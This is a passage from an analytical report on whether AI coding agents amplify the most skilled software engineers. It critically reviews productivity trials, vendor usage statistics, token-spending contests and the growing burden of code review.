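*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and each of their 246 tasks was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. If the tools amplified expertise, developers who knew their software this thoroughly should have gained a great deal.

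The result concerns tools from the first half of 2025 and provides little evidence about current ones. The study included no novices, so it can't show whether they would have gained more. It shows that expertise didn't guarantee a gain from the early agents, and that experts can be badly wrong about their own speed. On average, the developers' estimates of AI's effect on their time were too favourable by 40 percentage points.

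METR, which ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that in the new trial AI cut the returning developers' task times by 18%, though the interval runs from a 38% fall to a 9% rise. For the new developers, it estimates a 4% fall, with an interval from a 15% fall to a 9% rise.

The true gains were probably larger, because the trial had trouble recruiting developers willing to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number declined to take part for this reason, and that a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without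 it. If a small group of engineers does gain enormously from agents, they are among the people least likely to join such a trial.

Developers themselves report larger gains. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was three times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question's wording. The gap may arise because people use AI for tasks that it does quickly but that they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small data set.

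Seven respondents put their gain in value at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. In another case, METR thought agents probably were doing an impressive amount of productive work, but were increasing quantity more than value. Seven people are too few, and too little of their work is public, to settle whether tenfold gains exist. But METR's assessments suggest caution about estimates like Lin's, which have no published measurements behind them.

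### Why the results disagree

Each study has its own idea of who counts as a strong developer and what counts as a gain.

| Study | Tools | Who counts as stronger | What counts as a gain | Who gained more, in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete | Longer service, higher level or more earlier output | Pull requests | Weaker group, but chance could explain it |
| Demirer and colleagues | Autocomplete and both kinds of agent | More commits before adoption | Commits | Less active |
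| Daniotti and colleagues | AI tools up to 2024 | More experience | Contributions to Python projects | More experienced |
| Sarkar | Cursor's agent | More work experience | Acceptance of the agent's code | More experienced |
| Ye | Autocomplete | Longer on GitHub | Coding activity in firms' open-source projects | Longer on GitHub |

Demirer et al. and Daniotti et al. could be describing some of the same people. A senior engineer who spends most of the week in design meetings may make only one commit a fortnight, which puts them in the least active quarter despite their experience. An agent that turns a well-written paragraph into working code could triple that engineer's commits. The increase would look like levelling when researchers sort engineers by activity, but like amplifying when they sort by experience. Demirer et al. also count only public code, so their least active quarter may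 include full-time engineers whose work is mostly private.

Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by 199% among users of Claude Code, which people mostly run by typing commands, and by 43% among users of GitHub's own interactive agent. They suggest that Claude Code may attract more sophisticated programmers who would gain more from any tool. Claude Code may also be the better tool, and their method can't separate the two explanations.

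The tools changed so quickly that results from different years may not contradict each other. Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first weeks, the effect on commits was fairly steady through the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in late November. Since the same people were using the same product, the better model is a more likely cause than growing skill with the tool. Nobody has published a breakdown by skill for the models that followed, and a model that needs less guidance might just as easily favour weaker engineers as stronger ones.

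The studies also cover different groups. Cui and colleagues estimate the gain for people who used Copilot because they were invited to, while Demirer and colleagues estimate it for people who adopted a tool by choice. Neither figure applies to engineers who would use AI only because a manager insisted. If weaker engineers adopt a tool mainly when it suits their work, those who adopt it will show large gains, but the rest could gain much less.

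The evidence supports a weaker version of the premise than it first appears to. The most active developers add the most commits because they started so far ahead, but their increase is the smallest relative to their earlier output. Experience seems to help people use agents well, but no study has yet shown that the engineers who were best at designing and judging software gained most in finished work.

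### A test that could settle it

The test would have to measure engineers' skill before any of them received a new tool. Engineers from several firms could each complete a series of design and coding tasks in unfamiliar code, and judges could assess the work without knowing whose it was. One task wouldn't be enough, because programmers in Nichols's course changed rank so much from one assignment to the next. Researchers would separately record each engineer's usual output, years of experience and job level to see which of these predicted the gain from the tool.

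Developers would then be assigned tools at random. Since many developers now refuse to work without AI, the study might have to compare an older model with a newer one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had the same task and some form of AI, nobody could hold back the jobs that suited AI best. Also measuring participants' skill would show whether the newer model widened or narrowed the gap between more and less skilled participants.

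A fixed one-day task leaves out most of an engineer's job, including choosing what to build. A larger test would need to follow engineers through several months of ordinary work and count the changes that reached users and still worked some months later. It would also need to account for the hours colleagues spent reviewing and repairing each person's code. Otherwise, an engineer who handed twice as much code to an overworked reviewer would appear twice as productive.

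Testing whether top engineers gain most from the tools would take a great many participants. In Microsoft's experiment, the estimated gains of short- and long-serving developers differed by 26 percentage points, but the difference could still have been due to chance. Measuring the difference in effect between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many participants as measuring the average effect with the same precision. A claim about the top tenth requires even more, because so few participants belong to it.

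For each skill level, the researchers would report the gain in finished work, both as a percentage and in units. They would also report the share of all finished work done by the engineers who had ranked in the top tenth at the start. Suppose that group began with 20% of the work. If its output tripled while everyone else's rose by 15%, as Lin's estimate roughly implies, its share would rise to 39%. If everyone's output rose by the same percentage, the group's share would stay at 20%.

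## Who uses the tools most

No published study has run that test. People who believe a few engineers are pulling ahead mostly cite figures from companies that sell AI tools or software for monitoring engineers. These figures show that AI use is very uneven. But an engineer who uses a hundred times as many tokens as a colleague may ship only twice as much, and may have shipped twice as much before either of them had AI.

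### How uneven AI use is at Cursor

In Cursor's first Developer Habits Report, published in spring 2026, the Gini coefficient among users was 0.77 for lines of AI-written code, 0.75 for spending and 0.72 for tokens. (For the invented team of ten, the Gini for finished work was 0.50.) The top 5% of users generated about 47% of the AI-written lines and the lower half about 3.5%, so the average user in the top 5% generated roughly 130 times as many as the average user in the lower half.

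In *CFOs and the new economics of AI*, an article on Cursor's website, Topoleski calls these distributions more unequal than incomes in any country. But income statistics usually cover a year, while Cursor counts lines by the day or week, and because people use coding tools in bursts, the shorter period makes their use look more unequal. If ten engineers did equal amounts of AI coding, each in a different week, the Gini would be 0.9 for any one of those weeks but zero for the ten weeks together. Cursor's data also leave out code that its users write by hand or with a competitor's tool, so an engineer who works mostly in Claude Code would look like a light user.

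Much of the inequality may be between companies. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) cites data on AI spending by customers of Ramp, a payments company. The customer at the 99th percentile spends almost $90,000 a year per employee, while the median customer spends $136. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, found a similar gap in the use of autonomous agents. At the median company, agents opened about 2% of pull requests. At the 90th percentile, their share rose from 10% in January 2026 to 35% in April.

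Cursor's figures therefore combine engineers whose employers pay for almost any amount of AI with engineers on a small allowance. A high Gini coefficient across all of them doesn't show that use is as concentrated within a team, although it can be. At SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published *TokenBudgeting*, a few employees spend thousands or tens of thousands of dollars a day on AI, while others spend almost nothing.

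### From lines to merged pull requests

According to Topoleski, the Cursor user at the 99th percentile for AI-written lines produces 46 times as many a day as the median active user, while the user at the 99th percentile for merged pull requests merges 15 times as many a week as the median author of pull requests. The two ratios don't show how much of the extra code gets merged, because they may describe different people. Many active users may open no pull requests at all, and the top 1% by lines may not be the top 1% by pull requests. The median pull request has also more than doubled in size since the first week of January, according to Cursor.

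A ratio of 15 to 1 in changes merged into the shared code is still large, but Cursor gives no equivalent figure from before AI. Demirer and colleagues found that the most active quarter of developers made about 50 times as many commits as the least active quarter before either group had interactive agents, so a wide gap today doesn't show that AI caused it.

Topoleski nevertheless concludes that "a small number of people are getting an enormous amount of leverage". The article also cites an analysis by the consulting firm BCG in which revenue grew 16.5% a year at companies in the top fifth for token use and 5.1% at those in the bottom fifth. Growing companies have more money for tokens and more software to build, so the growth may have caused the token use. Cursor earns more when customers use more AI, and the article announces a council of finance chiefs that will discuss how to tie AI spending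 to value.

### Whether the gap is widening

Cursor's spring report states that the gap in output between its heaviest users and ordinary users is widening. The report's figures support this only if the gap is measured as the difference in lines of code.

| AI-written lines a week | January 2025 | May 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median user | 176 | 712 | 4.0 times |
| 90th percentile | about 2,500 | about 8,800 | 3.5 times |
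| Absolute gap | about 2,300 | about 8,100 | 3.5 times |
| Ratio (p90/p50) | about 14 | about 12 | – |

The absolute gap more than tripled, but the ratio fell because the median grew slightly faster. The lower ratio doesn't establish that usage levelled out, because the percentiles describe whoever was using Cursor at the time, not the same people throughout. AI-written lines can also increase without engineers producing more code. An engineer who used to type 500 lines a week and now has Cursor write them has gone from 0 to 500 by this measure, with no change in output. If ordinary users had more typing left to hand over in early 2025 than heavy users did, some of their catching up was only Cursor writing code they would have typed themselves.

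The gap in token use, by contrast, has widened. Between October 2025 and spring 2026, weekly use of Claude Code at the 90th percentile rose from 50 million to 170 million tokens per user, according to Jellyfish, while the median stayed flat, so both the difference and the ratio between them grew. However, at a typical company, the median user's monthly AI bill rose from about $5 in August 2025 to $81 in May 2026, which suggests that ordinary users also increased their use. The samples differ, so we can't compare Cursor's trend directly with Jellyfish's, but AI use could become more concentrated while AI-written code becomes less so.

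### How the heaviest users work

The clearest difference between heavy and ordinary users is that heavy users run several agents at once. In *The asymmetry of token consumption*, another article from Cursor, Hollick reports that the top 10% of users consumed nearly two thirds of all tokens over four weeks.

| Share of users who, in four weeks, started a chat while | Most engaged users | Users between the 50th and 90th percentiles |
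|---|---|---|
| at least one other agent was running | 86.6% | 25.2% |
| at least two other agents were running | 40.4% | 3.1% |

Users who did this even once in four weeks were counted. The comparison is also partly circular if "most engaged" means using the most tokens, because running more agents uses more tokens. The same problem affects Cursor's figures for subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts to handle part of a task. On one day in June, 81% of power users and 15% of users in the middle band used subagents, but Cursor had sorted these groups by token use.

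Few engineers seem to direct the "fleets of agents" that Brian Armstrong wants at Coinbase. Jellyfish found that 84% of active users never ran more than two agents at a time. Even the few who launched four or more spent over 80% of their session time attending to one. Jellyfish attributes this to the limits of human attention, which also keep an engineer with agents from becoming a superstar in Rosen's sense.

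The exception may be a very small group at the top. In WorkOS's *Nicholas Arcolano on why 10x the tokens buys only 2x the output* (2026), Jellyfish's head of research describes the 2% of engineers who each use 500 million tokens a week and let their agents work mostly alone. Below them are engineers who run several agents but stay involved with each. "You can only babysit so many robots", Arcolano says of this group. A third group uses an agent as a sort of advanced autocomplete.

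Among the longest 1% of Claude Code sessions, those with little human intervention produced about 11 times as many net lines of code as heavily supervised ones, according to Jellyfish, which suggests that power users are better at setting up the work. But engineers may also leave an agent alone when the task is easy and step in when something goes wrong, in which case a difficult task would cause both the supervision and the low output.

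Use also depends on the kind of work. Hollick finds that the most engaged users accept a larger share of their code in Rust, Go and TypeScript, and that conversations about systems and backend code (the parts of software that users don't see) tend to use more tokens. Arcolano, who does data science, told WorkOS that he struggles to let agents work alone on it because nobody can specify in advance what exploring data will require. An excellent engineer doing that work could easily be a light user.

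### Heavy users were already ahead

The best evidence on which engineers use the tools most comes from GitClear, a company that sells software for measuring engineers' output. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) combines GitClear's records of code changes with usage data from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. It covers 2,172 developer-weeks (one developer's work in one week) in commercial teams between September and December 2025. GitClear's main measure is "Diff Delta", a score for substantive, lasting changes to code.

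The last row of this table, from LeadDev's *AI doesn't create great developers, it amplifies them* (2026), compares developers with themselves a year earlier.

| | Non-users | Regular users | Power users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Delta a week | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Commits a week | 4.3 | 22.5 | 61 |
| Lines soon rewritten or deleted, a week | 9 | 87 | 173 |
| Change in median Diff Delta over a year | about −2% | 12% | 81% |

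Regular users, who work with AI daily, produced about four times as much lasting code as non-users, but only 12% more than they had a year before. Harding combines Diff Delta with commits and finds a 25% increase, still much smaller than the gap with non-users.

The regular users were already well ahead a year earlier. Dividing their 938 by 1.12 to remove the 12% increase gives about 840 for the year before, and adjusting for the non-users' small decline gives about 225 for them. The regular users' lead therefore grew from about 3.7 to 1 to about 4.2 to 1 over the year. Although this calculation is rough, the past year's AI use is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

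Harding offers three reasons why the heavier users were ahead. Senior engineers, who work on more of the code, often adopt new tools first. Startups also tend to adopt early, and their median developer produces 89% more lasting code than the median developer at a large company. Finally, engineers use AI more in weeks when they are building something new and have few meetings. GitClear sorts people by their use in a given week, so the same engineer could count as a non-user during a week of planning and a regular user the next. The evidence about seniority is weaker than the evidence about startups, because Harding infers seniority partly from how many commits the regular users make.

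The 12% increase doesn't isolate AI's effect either. Many engineers already had some AI help in late 2024, and the comparison leaves out whatever they had gained by then. But a week of heavy AI use is probably busier than the same week a year earlier, which makes the increase look too large. DX, which also sells measurement tools, found a similar increase of 10–15% in pull requests between November 2024 and February 2026. It also found that people who still didn't use AI were merging more than before, so some of the increase may have had other causes.

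The power users' 81% is the figure that best supports the idea that AI amplifies the best engineers, and LeadDev interprets GitClear's results that way. Harding warns that the group was too small for its results to be statistically significant. Its members also use AI heavily now, but may not have been the best engineers beforehand. A developer given a large new project will use more AI and write more code than last year, even if the tool has little effect. When Demirer and colleagues sorted developers by their activity before adoption, the most active had the smallest percentage gains.

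The non-users' slight decline also doesn't show that AI would do little for them, since they hadn't used it. If strong engineers adopt the tools first, their lead will grow for a while even if the tools would eventually raise everyone's output by the same percentage. A firm that dismissed slower adopters during that period could lose people who were about to make similar gains.

LeadDev describes GitClear's sample as more than 2,000 developers, but it is 2,172 developer-weeks, which would come from only about 125 people if the same people worked in every week of the study. The sample includes only teams that connected their AI accounts to GitClear, and someone who copied code from a chatbot that GitClear doesn't track would count as a non-user. GitClear has a reason to persuade firms to measure AI's effects, but no obvious reason to prefer a large effect over a small one.

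### What the extra tokens buy

Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026) covers AI use and merged work among 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026. The median developer used about 51 million tokens a month, and the developer at the 90th percentile used about 380 million.

| First quarter of 2026 | Lowest-spending fifth | Highest-spending fifth |
|---|---|---|
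| Spending on tokens | about $3 | $1,822 |
| Merged pull requests | 11 | 23 |
| Token cost per merged pull request | $0.28 | $89.32 |

Developers who spent the most on AI tokens merged about twice as many pull requests as those who hardly used AI. If AI caused the whole difference, each of the 12 additional pull requests would have cost about $150. If heavy users were already more productive, as GitClear's data suggest, AI caused fewer than 12 additional pull requests, and each of those cost more than $150.

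Heavy AI use may still be worth the cost to an employer. Jellyfish puts a junior American developer's salary at about $12,500 a month, or roughly $1,600 per pull request at the highest-spending group's rate. But a twofold difference in merged pull requests is far too small for one engineer to replace nine others.

Pull request counts leave out some of the work heavy users do. Jellyfish notes that engineers use agents for prototypes they never intend to merge, and that companies with higher AI use produce larger pull requests. The difference in output may therefore be more than twofold. But Cursor's data on cloud agents show returns falling as use rises. About a third of single-turn conversations lead to a pull request, compared with more than four fifths of those with 12 or more turns, while the share of pull requests that people merge falls from 67% to 59%. That is about 22 merged pull requests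 per hundred short conversations and 48 per hundred long ones. Some of the short conversations may have been questions that didn't need a pull request.

Token use is a particularly poor measure of output because so few tokens are new code. In Jellyfish's data, 96% of tokens came from tools loading stored material, mostly existing code, back into the model, and only 0.4% were code that the model wrote. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that agents that used more tokens were not more accurate, and that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate cost. On the same tasks, two of the models it tested used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than a third model. Two engineers doing identical work could therefore appear at opposite ends of a company's usage ranking because they chose different models.

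Jellyfish sells tools for managing token costs, so it benefits when managers worry about waste, while Cursor benefits when they want more AI. Jellyfish's figures cover only its own customers, so they probably leave out many freelancers and very small firms, where one person with agents might be doing work that would otherwise need a team.

### Contests to use the most tokens

Some heavy use of AI tools has served only to increase token counts. In early 2026, companies including Meta and Salesforce encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible, according to Huang and colleagues. A Meta employee built a dashboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked the company's top 250 users, who competed for titles such as "Token Legend". Some had agents do research for hours just to use up tokens. Meta's employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the heaviest user accounted for about 280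 billion, as much as 5,500 median developers in Jellyfish's sample.

A contest like this can concentrate token use without increasing output. Suppose ten engineers each use 10 million tokens, and then one leaves an agent running all weekend that uses another 100 million without helping the team ship anything more. That engineer's share of the team's tokens rises from 10% to 55%, and the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.45. Gergely asks whether some of Cursor's top 1%, who generate 30,000–40,000 lines a week, are trying to climb leaderboards.

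Nobody has published an estimate of how much contests inflate the usage figures. Huang and colleagues, who spoke to more than 50 companies, consider Meta's case unusual and blame it on poor incentives and lax oversight. They found that most employees at many organisations don't come close to their AI spending limits. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of AI spending to investors and predicts continued growth, so it has some interest in presenting the waste as exceptional.

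Amazon employees also competed, running agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank, which Amazon dropped in May, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In October, the company published new guidance for its engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. In it, Terkowitz (2026) writes that Amazon's most prolific engineers have shown that using AI defines neither an engineer's job nor what the engineer produces. Those engineers may still use AI heavily. Terkowitz tells every engineer to learn the tools as soon as possible, but calls counts of tokens and code changes "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters.

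In the same memo, Amazon defends those counts, saying they correlate well with the results it cares about. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, quotes its explanation that the teams that have embraced AI most are delivering more while those that haven't are "falling behind". Amazon gives no figures, and the correlation could come from selection as easily as from the tools. The company also sells AI services, offers its guidance as a model for customers, and wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week.

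The memo asks managers to find out why people at the 10th percentile of AI use aren't using it effectively, and to check whether those at the 90th are delivering correspondingly more. To separate the tool's effect from selection, a manager would have to compare the heavy users' work with what the same people delivered before they used AI heavily, on projects of similar difficulty. Comparing them with lighter users would mostly show who was already delivering more.

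## Where expert time goes when code is cheap

The third premise is that the extra code becomes finished software without more people. Demirer and colleagues found that developers who adopt AI tools make far more commits but publish only a few more releases, so something after the writing stage must be slowing the work. Review is the most likely cause, because a person usually has to read a change before it joins the shared code. AI may therefore spread the writing of code across more people while leaving more decisions about that code to the few who can judge it. That would concentrate review, whereas Miessler and others expect finished software and jobs to become concentrated.

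### When review is scarce

A production function, which is a formula for how inputs combine into output, can show how much a shortage of review holds a team back. Let C be the code a team writes, R the review it does and Y its finished software:

Y = (½C^ρ + ½R^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −3

C and R both start at 1, so Y does too. The formula has the same form as Demirer and colleagues', with equal weights for simplicity. Setting ρ to −3 gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, the value that best fitted their autocomplete results. At that elasticity, extra code is of little use without extra review.

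If AI triples the amount of code and the amount of reviewing stays the same, output becomes (½ × 3⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3) = 1.24, a gain of 24%. With unlimited code, the first term vanishes and output is 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26, so the gain rises to only 26%.

At the start, either 10% more code or 10% more review would have raised output by about 4.5%. Once code has tripled, 10% more code raises output by 0.3% and 10% more review raises it by 9.6%. A firm in this position gains far more from another good reviewer than from another fast coder, so it should be willing to pay more for reviewers. Whether it must pay more depends on how many of its engineers can review well.

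| Change in finished software | Writing three times as fast | Writing instant |
|---|---|---|
| Same review as before | 24% | 26% |
| Each hour of review achieves a fifth less | 0% | 1% |
| Engineers move time from writing to review | 55% | 152% |

The second row allows for AI-written code being harder to review, perhaps because the person who submitted it can't explain it. The third row assumes that all engineers review equally well and start by splitting their time equally between writing and review. When writing becomes three times as fast, they do best by spending 70% of their time reviewing. If only two engineers in a team of ten can judge the code, the team's output stays near the level in the first row and those two become very valuable. The team ships much more if all ten can judge it, and judgement is then no more concentrated than before.

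### More code at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton provide the most direct test of the premise. Their data come from Jellyfish's customers and cover about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, task updates and calendar entries. They compare firms that adopted AI at different times, which is fair only if the adopters would otherwise have changed in the same way as the other firms. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long legal approval, security checks and pilots took, although a fast-growing firm might speed up these steps.

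| After a firm adopts | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12%, not significant | 30% |
| Commits | 9% | 20% |
| Pull requests | 5%, not significant | 23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | no significant change | no significant change, and a rise above 12% ruled out |

Chen and Stratton measured finished work in Jira, a widely used issue tracker. They counted issues, which a team resolves once the code is live, and "epics", which are whole projects or features. A steady count might have hidden a real gain if agents led teams to put more work into each issue. To check, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

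They found that work slowed down at review after firms adopted agents. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. In the formula above, 30% more code with unchanged review raises output by 11%, just under the 12% gain that the study couldn't rule out. If each hour of review also achieved about 14% less, the gain would disappear. The data are therefore compatible with either a modest gain in finished software or no gain.

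Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment either. For agents, they rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff and of more than 13.8% in its engineers. The limit for engineers is loose, since a firm with 100 engineers could have lost 13 without exceeding it. The limit for total staff is tighter but less informative about engineers. If engineers are a fifth of a firm's staff, dismissing a tenth of them reduces the total by only 2%.

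So the firms produced more code without more people, but their software output did not measurably increase. The estimates average over firms where nearly everyone used an agent and firms where only a few teams did, so the effect of thorough adoption could be larger. They also cover only about the first year of widespread agent use.

Jellyfish, commenting on an earlier version of the study, suggests some explanations besides review. Cautious firms may have used AI to fix old bugs instead of building new features, and engineers may have spent the saved time on testing or cleaning up existing code. Extra testing could well be missing from a count of issues. But teams usually track bugs as issues, so fixing old ones should have raised the count.

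### Who does the extra reviewing

Chen and Stratton report averages, so we can't tell which engineers spent longer on review. Open-source projects keep a public record of every reviewer. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) uses that record to study how GitHub Copilot changed the division of work. When GitHub launched a preview of Copilot in June 2021, it endorsed Copilot for five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. Xu and colleagues compared Microsoft's open-source projects in those languages with its projects in others, such as Java and C, from a year before the launch to a year after it.

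Projects in the supported languages gained 17.7% in lines of code and about 4% in commits and pull requests. Rework, meaning commits that a contributor adds to a pull request after first submitting it, rose by 2.4% after adjusting for the larger number of pull requests. The next table sorts 1,699 contributors by how many commits they had made before Copilot. Changes in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

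| Contributors | Commits | Pull requests | Reviews | Projects reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 43.5% | 17.7% | (1%) | (1%) |
| Second quarter | 12% | (8%) | (1%) | (1%) |
| Third quarter | (−4%) | (4%) | (−1%) | (1%) |
| Most active quarter, or "core" | −19% | (7%) | (6.5%) | 5% |

Code writing spread to less active contributors, while core contributors wrote less and seem to have reviewed more. Xu and colleagues conclude that AI shifts the burden of maintaining software onto a shrinking group of experts. The pattern fits that conclusion, but the size of the changes doesn't support it very well. Core contributors had been making 976 commits and 166 reviews a year. A 6.5% rise in reviews is about 11 more a year, and a 19% fall in commits is about 185 fewer. One extra review a month is unlikely to explain a drop of 15 commits a month.

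Core contributors also opened no fewer pull requests than before, so they may have bundled a similar amount of work into fewer commits. Another possibility is regression to the mean. Some people are in the most active quarter of contributors because they had an unusually busy year, and they tend to do less the next year with or without Copilot. The least active tend to do more for the same reason. Comparing each group with equally active people in the unsupported languages would remove this effect, but Xu and colleagues don't make clear whether they did. The rise in rework is better evidence that AI-assisted contributions gave reviewers more to do, because it doesn't depend on sorting people by activity.

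Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conversation to Contribution*, studied more recent tools, including Cursor and Claude Code. They found 1,356 open-source projects whose developers saved their conversations with the AI alongside the code. For 608 of these, they could compare GitHub activity before and after the first saved conversation. The average number of active contributors rose from 1.4 to 1.7, and commits became less concentrated, measured by both the top contributor's share and the Herfindahl index. Comments and reviews were concentrated among very few people both before and after adoption.

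Most of the projects were tiny, so this may not show that writing code is spreading to more people while judgement stays with a few. The median project had one active contributor both before and after. When a second person joins a one-person project, concentration falls whatever tools they use. Fang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 114 more mature projects, which averaged five contributors and three and a half years of age. Contributor concentration did not fall in the same way there, and the share of contributors who were active dropped from 88% to 74%. Comments and reviews stayed as concentrated as before in both groups.

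The study has no control group, and average monthly commits in the 608 projects fell from 19 to 8, so many projects may already have been past their busy early months. We can reasonably conclude that AI didn't bring many new people into reviewing. But the busiest reviewers' share of reviewing didn't rise either, so this is evidence that judgement stays concentrated, not that it becomes more concentrated.

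### Maintainers with a tool of their own

Core contributors can use AI too, and it might relieve them of more work than it creates. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) studied maintainers who received Copilot free because their projects were among the most popular on GitHub. According to a summary on the podcast site Podbean, they used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above a cutoff with people just below it. The two groups should be almost identical apart from free access to the tool.

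Maintainers with free access to Copilot shifted effort from project management towards coding. They worked more on their own and less with others, and explored new things more. The effects were larger among lower-ability maintainers. Hoffmann and colleagues infer that AI could flatten hierarchies, since people who can solve more problems alone need less coordination. An earlier version of the study, *Generative AI and Distributed Work* (2024), focuses on how AI might lighten the load of "linchpin" contributors, who do a disproportionate share of a project's work.

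This need not contradict Xu and colleagues, who found that the busiest contributors wrote less code, because the two studies measure different things. Maintainers just above and just below the cutoff presumably face similar numbers of contributions from strangers using AI, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of having the tool oneself. Xu and colleagues compare whole programming languages, so their result includes both that effect and the effect of strangers' contributions. A maintainer could therefore save an hour on coding with Copilot and lose two hours to other people's AI-assisted pull requests.

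Which effect is stronger in a firm may depend on how the firm assigns work. A volunteer can ignore a stranger's pull request for months, but an employed senior engineer usually has to deal with a colleague's. Firms also tend to change their routines slowly. A review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that open-source developers had reorganised their work around AI, while traditional companies often saw little organisational change.

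### Supervising one's own AI

Engineers who use AI also judge code before any reviewer sees it, because they must decide whether to accept the tool's output. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, treat this as part of "supervisory engineering work", which they define as directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes. This work is broader than review because it includes shaping the code before and while the AI writes it.

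Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional engineers who used AI assistants in October 2024 and again in April 2025. In the second survey, 82% felt that they spent less time writing code when using AI, and 2% felt that they spent more. Reviewing was the only one of the six tasks in the survey that respondents rated, on average, as taking more time, and the increase was slight (3.15 on a scale where 3 meant "about the same"). Among the 88 people whose answers could be compared across both surveys, the balance shifted significantly from designing, writing and restructuring code towards reviewing, testing and debugging it. The share of respondents who named maintainability as their main worry about AI rose from 3% to 19%.

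These findings rest on engineers' impressions of how they spend their time, which can be wrong. Developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how AI affected their speed. Vella and Blincoe recruited largely through professional networks, and 41% of the first group lived in New Zealand. Both surveys also predate the wide use of agents. But if the shift is real, it weakens the idea that only a few engineers exercise judgement. The respondents ranged from juniors to senior engineers and managers, and everyone who uses an AI coding tool has to supervise it to some extent. Juniors who check AI code all day may also learn to judge code sooner, if someone points out what they miss.

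Task records don't show engineers moving to higher-level work either. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton used AI to classify about 17 million Jira issues from 500 firms. Before firms adopted Copilot or Cursor, 54% of an engineer's monthly tasks were coding tasks that need little knowledge of the company, which are the kind AI speeds up. Adoption raised this share by one percentage point, leaving a slightly smaller share for other tasks, which were more likely to need planning, decisions and collaboration.

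This is compatible with engineers spending less time writing code, because they can finish more coding tasks in fewer hours if each task takes less time. The records may miss some of the change, because teams seldom create a separate issue for reviewing a colleague's pull request. Chen and Stratton also warn that agents may affect the mix of tasks very differently from the interactive tools in their analysis.

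### Code from people who aren't engineers

People outside engineering already use Cursor's agent. If they can produce working software with such tools, many more people could write code. Anthropic has examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people, partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. It describes the data only as early signals.

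Much less is known about how often such people's code reaches users. In Fang and colleagues' survey, 76% of respondents agreed that AI makes it easier to contribute to open source, and 80% said it makes them more comfortable about a first contribution. But only 25 people replied, and nearly all had at least intermediate programming experience. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 GitHub survey that found that more than a third of contributors to the ten most popular open-source projects had made their first contribution after signing up for Copilot. Many of those newcomers may have been professional engineers who had never worked on open source.

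Reviewers' workload depends on where the code runs and what it connects to. Suppose a customer support employee uses an agent to build a page that sorts complaints by topic. If it runs on that person's laptop with an exported file, no engineer needs to see it, and the firm has gained a program and another person who can make software. If it connects to the live customer database, an engineer has to check who can see the data and what happens when the page fails. Ten such projects in a month could take days of that engineer's time.

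The same thing can happen when outsiders report problems instead of submitting code. cURL, an open-source tool for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. Xu and colleagues write that it stopped in January 2026 because AI-generated reports were taking up its reviewers' attention without revealing flaws they could fix. An expert may need an afternoon to disprove a report that took a minute to generate. Unless a project can reject bad submissions quickly, making it easier to contribute leaves its experts less time for other work.

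### Code at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures suggest how far the imbalance between writing and reviewing code can go. The company disclosed in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude now writes 90% of its code, as LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports. In an amended version, it added that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as the average for 2024, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

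An engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500. A colleague reading 400 lines an hour would need more than 11 hours to read them. Some of that code may be tests or generated files that don't need close reading, but if even a third of it does, two engineers who review each other's work would each spend nearly half of an eight-hour day reading. Anthropic's engineers almost certainly don't check code the way they did in 2024.

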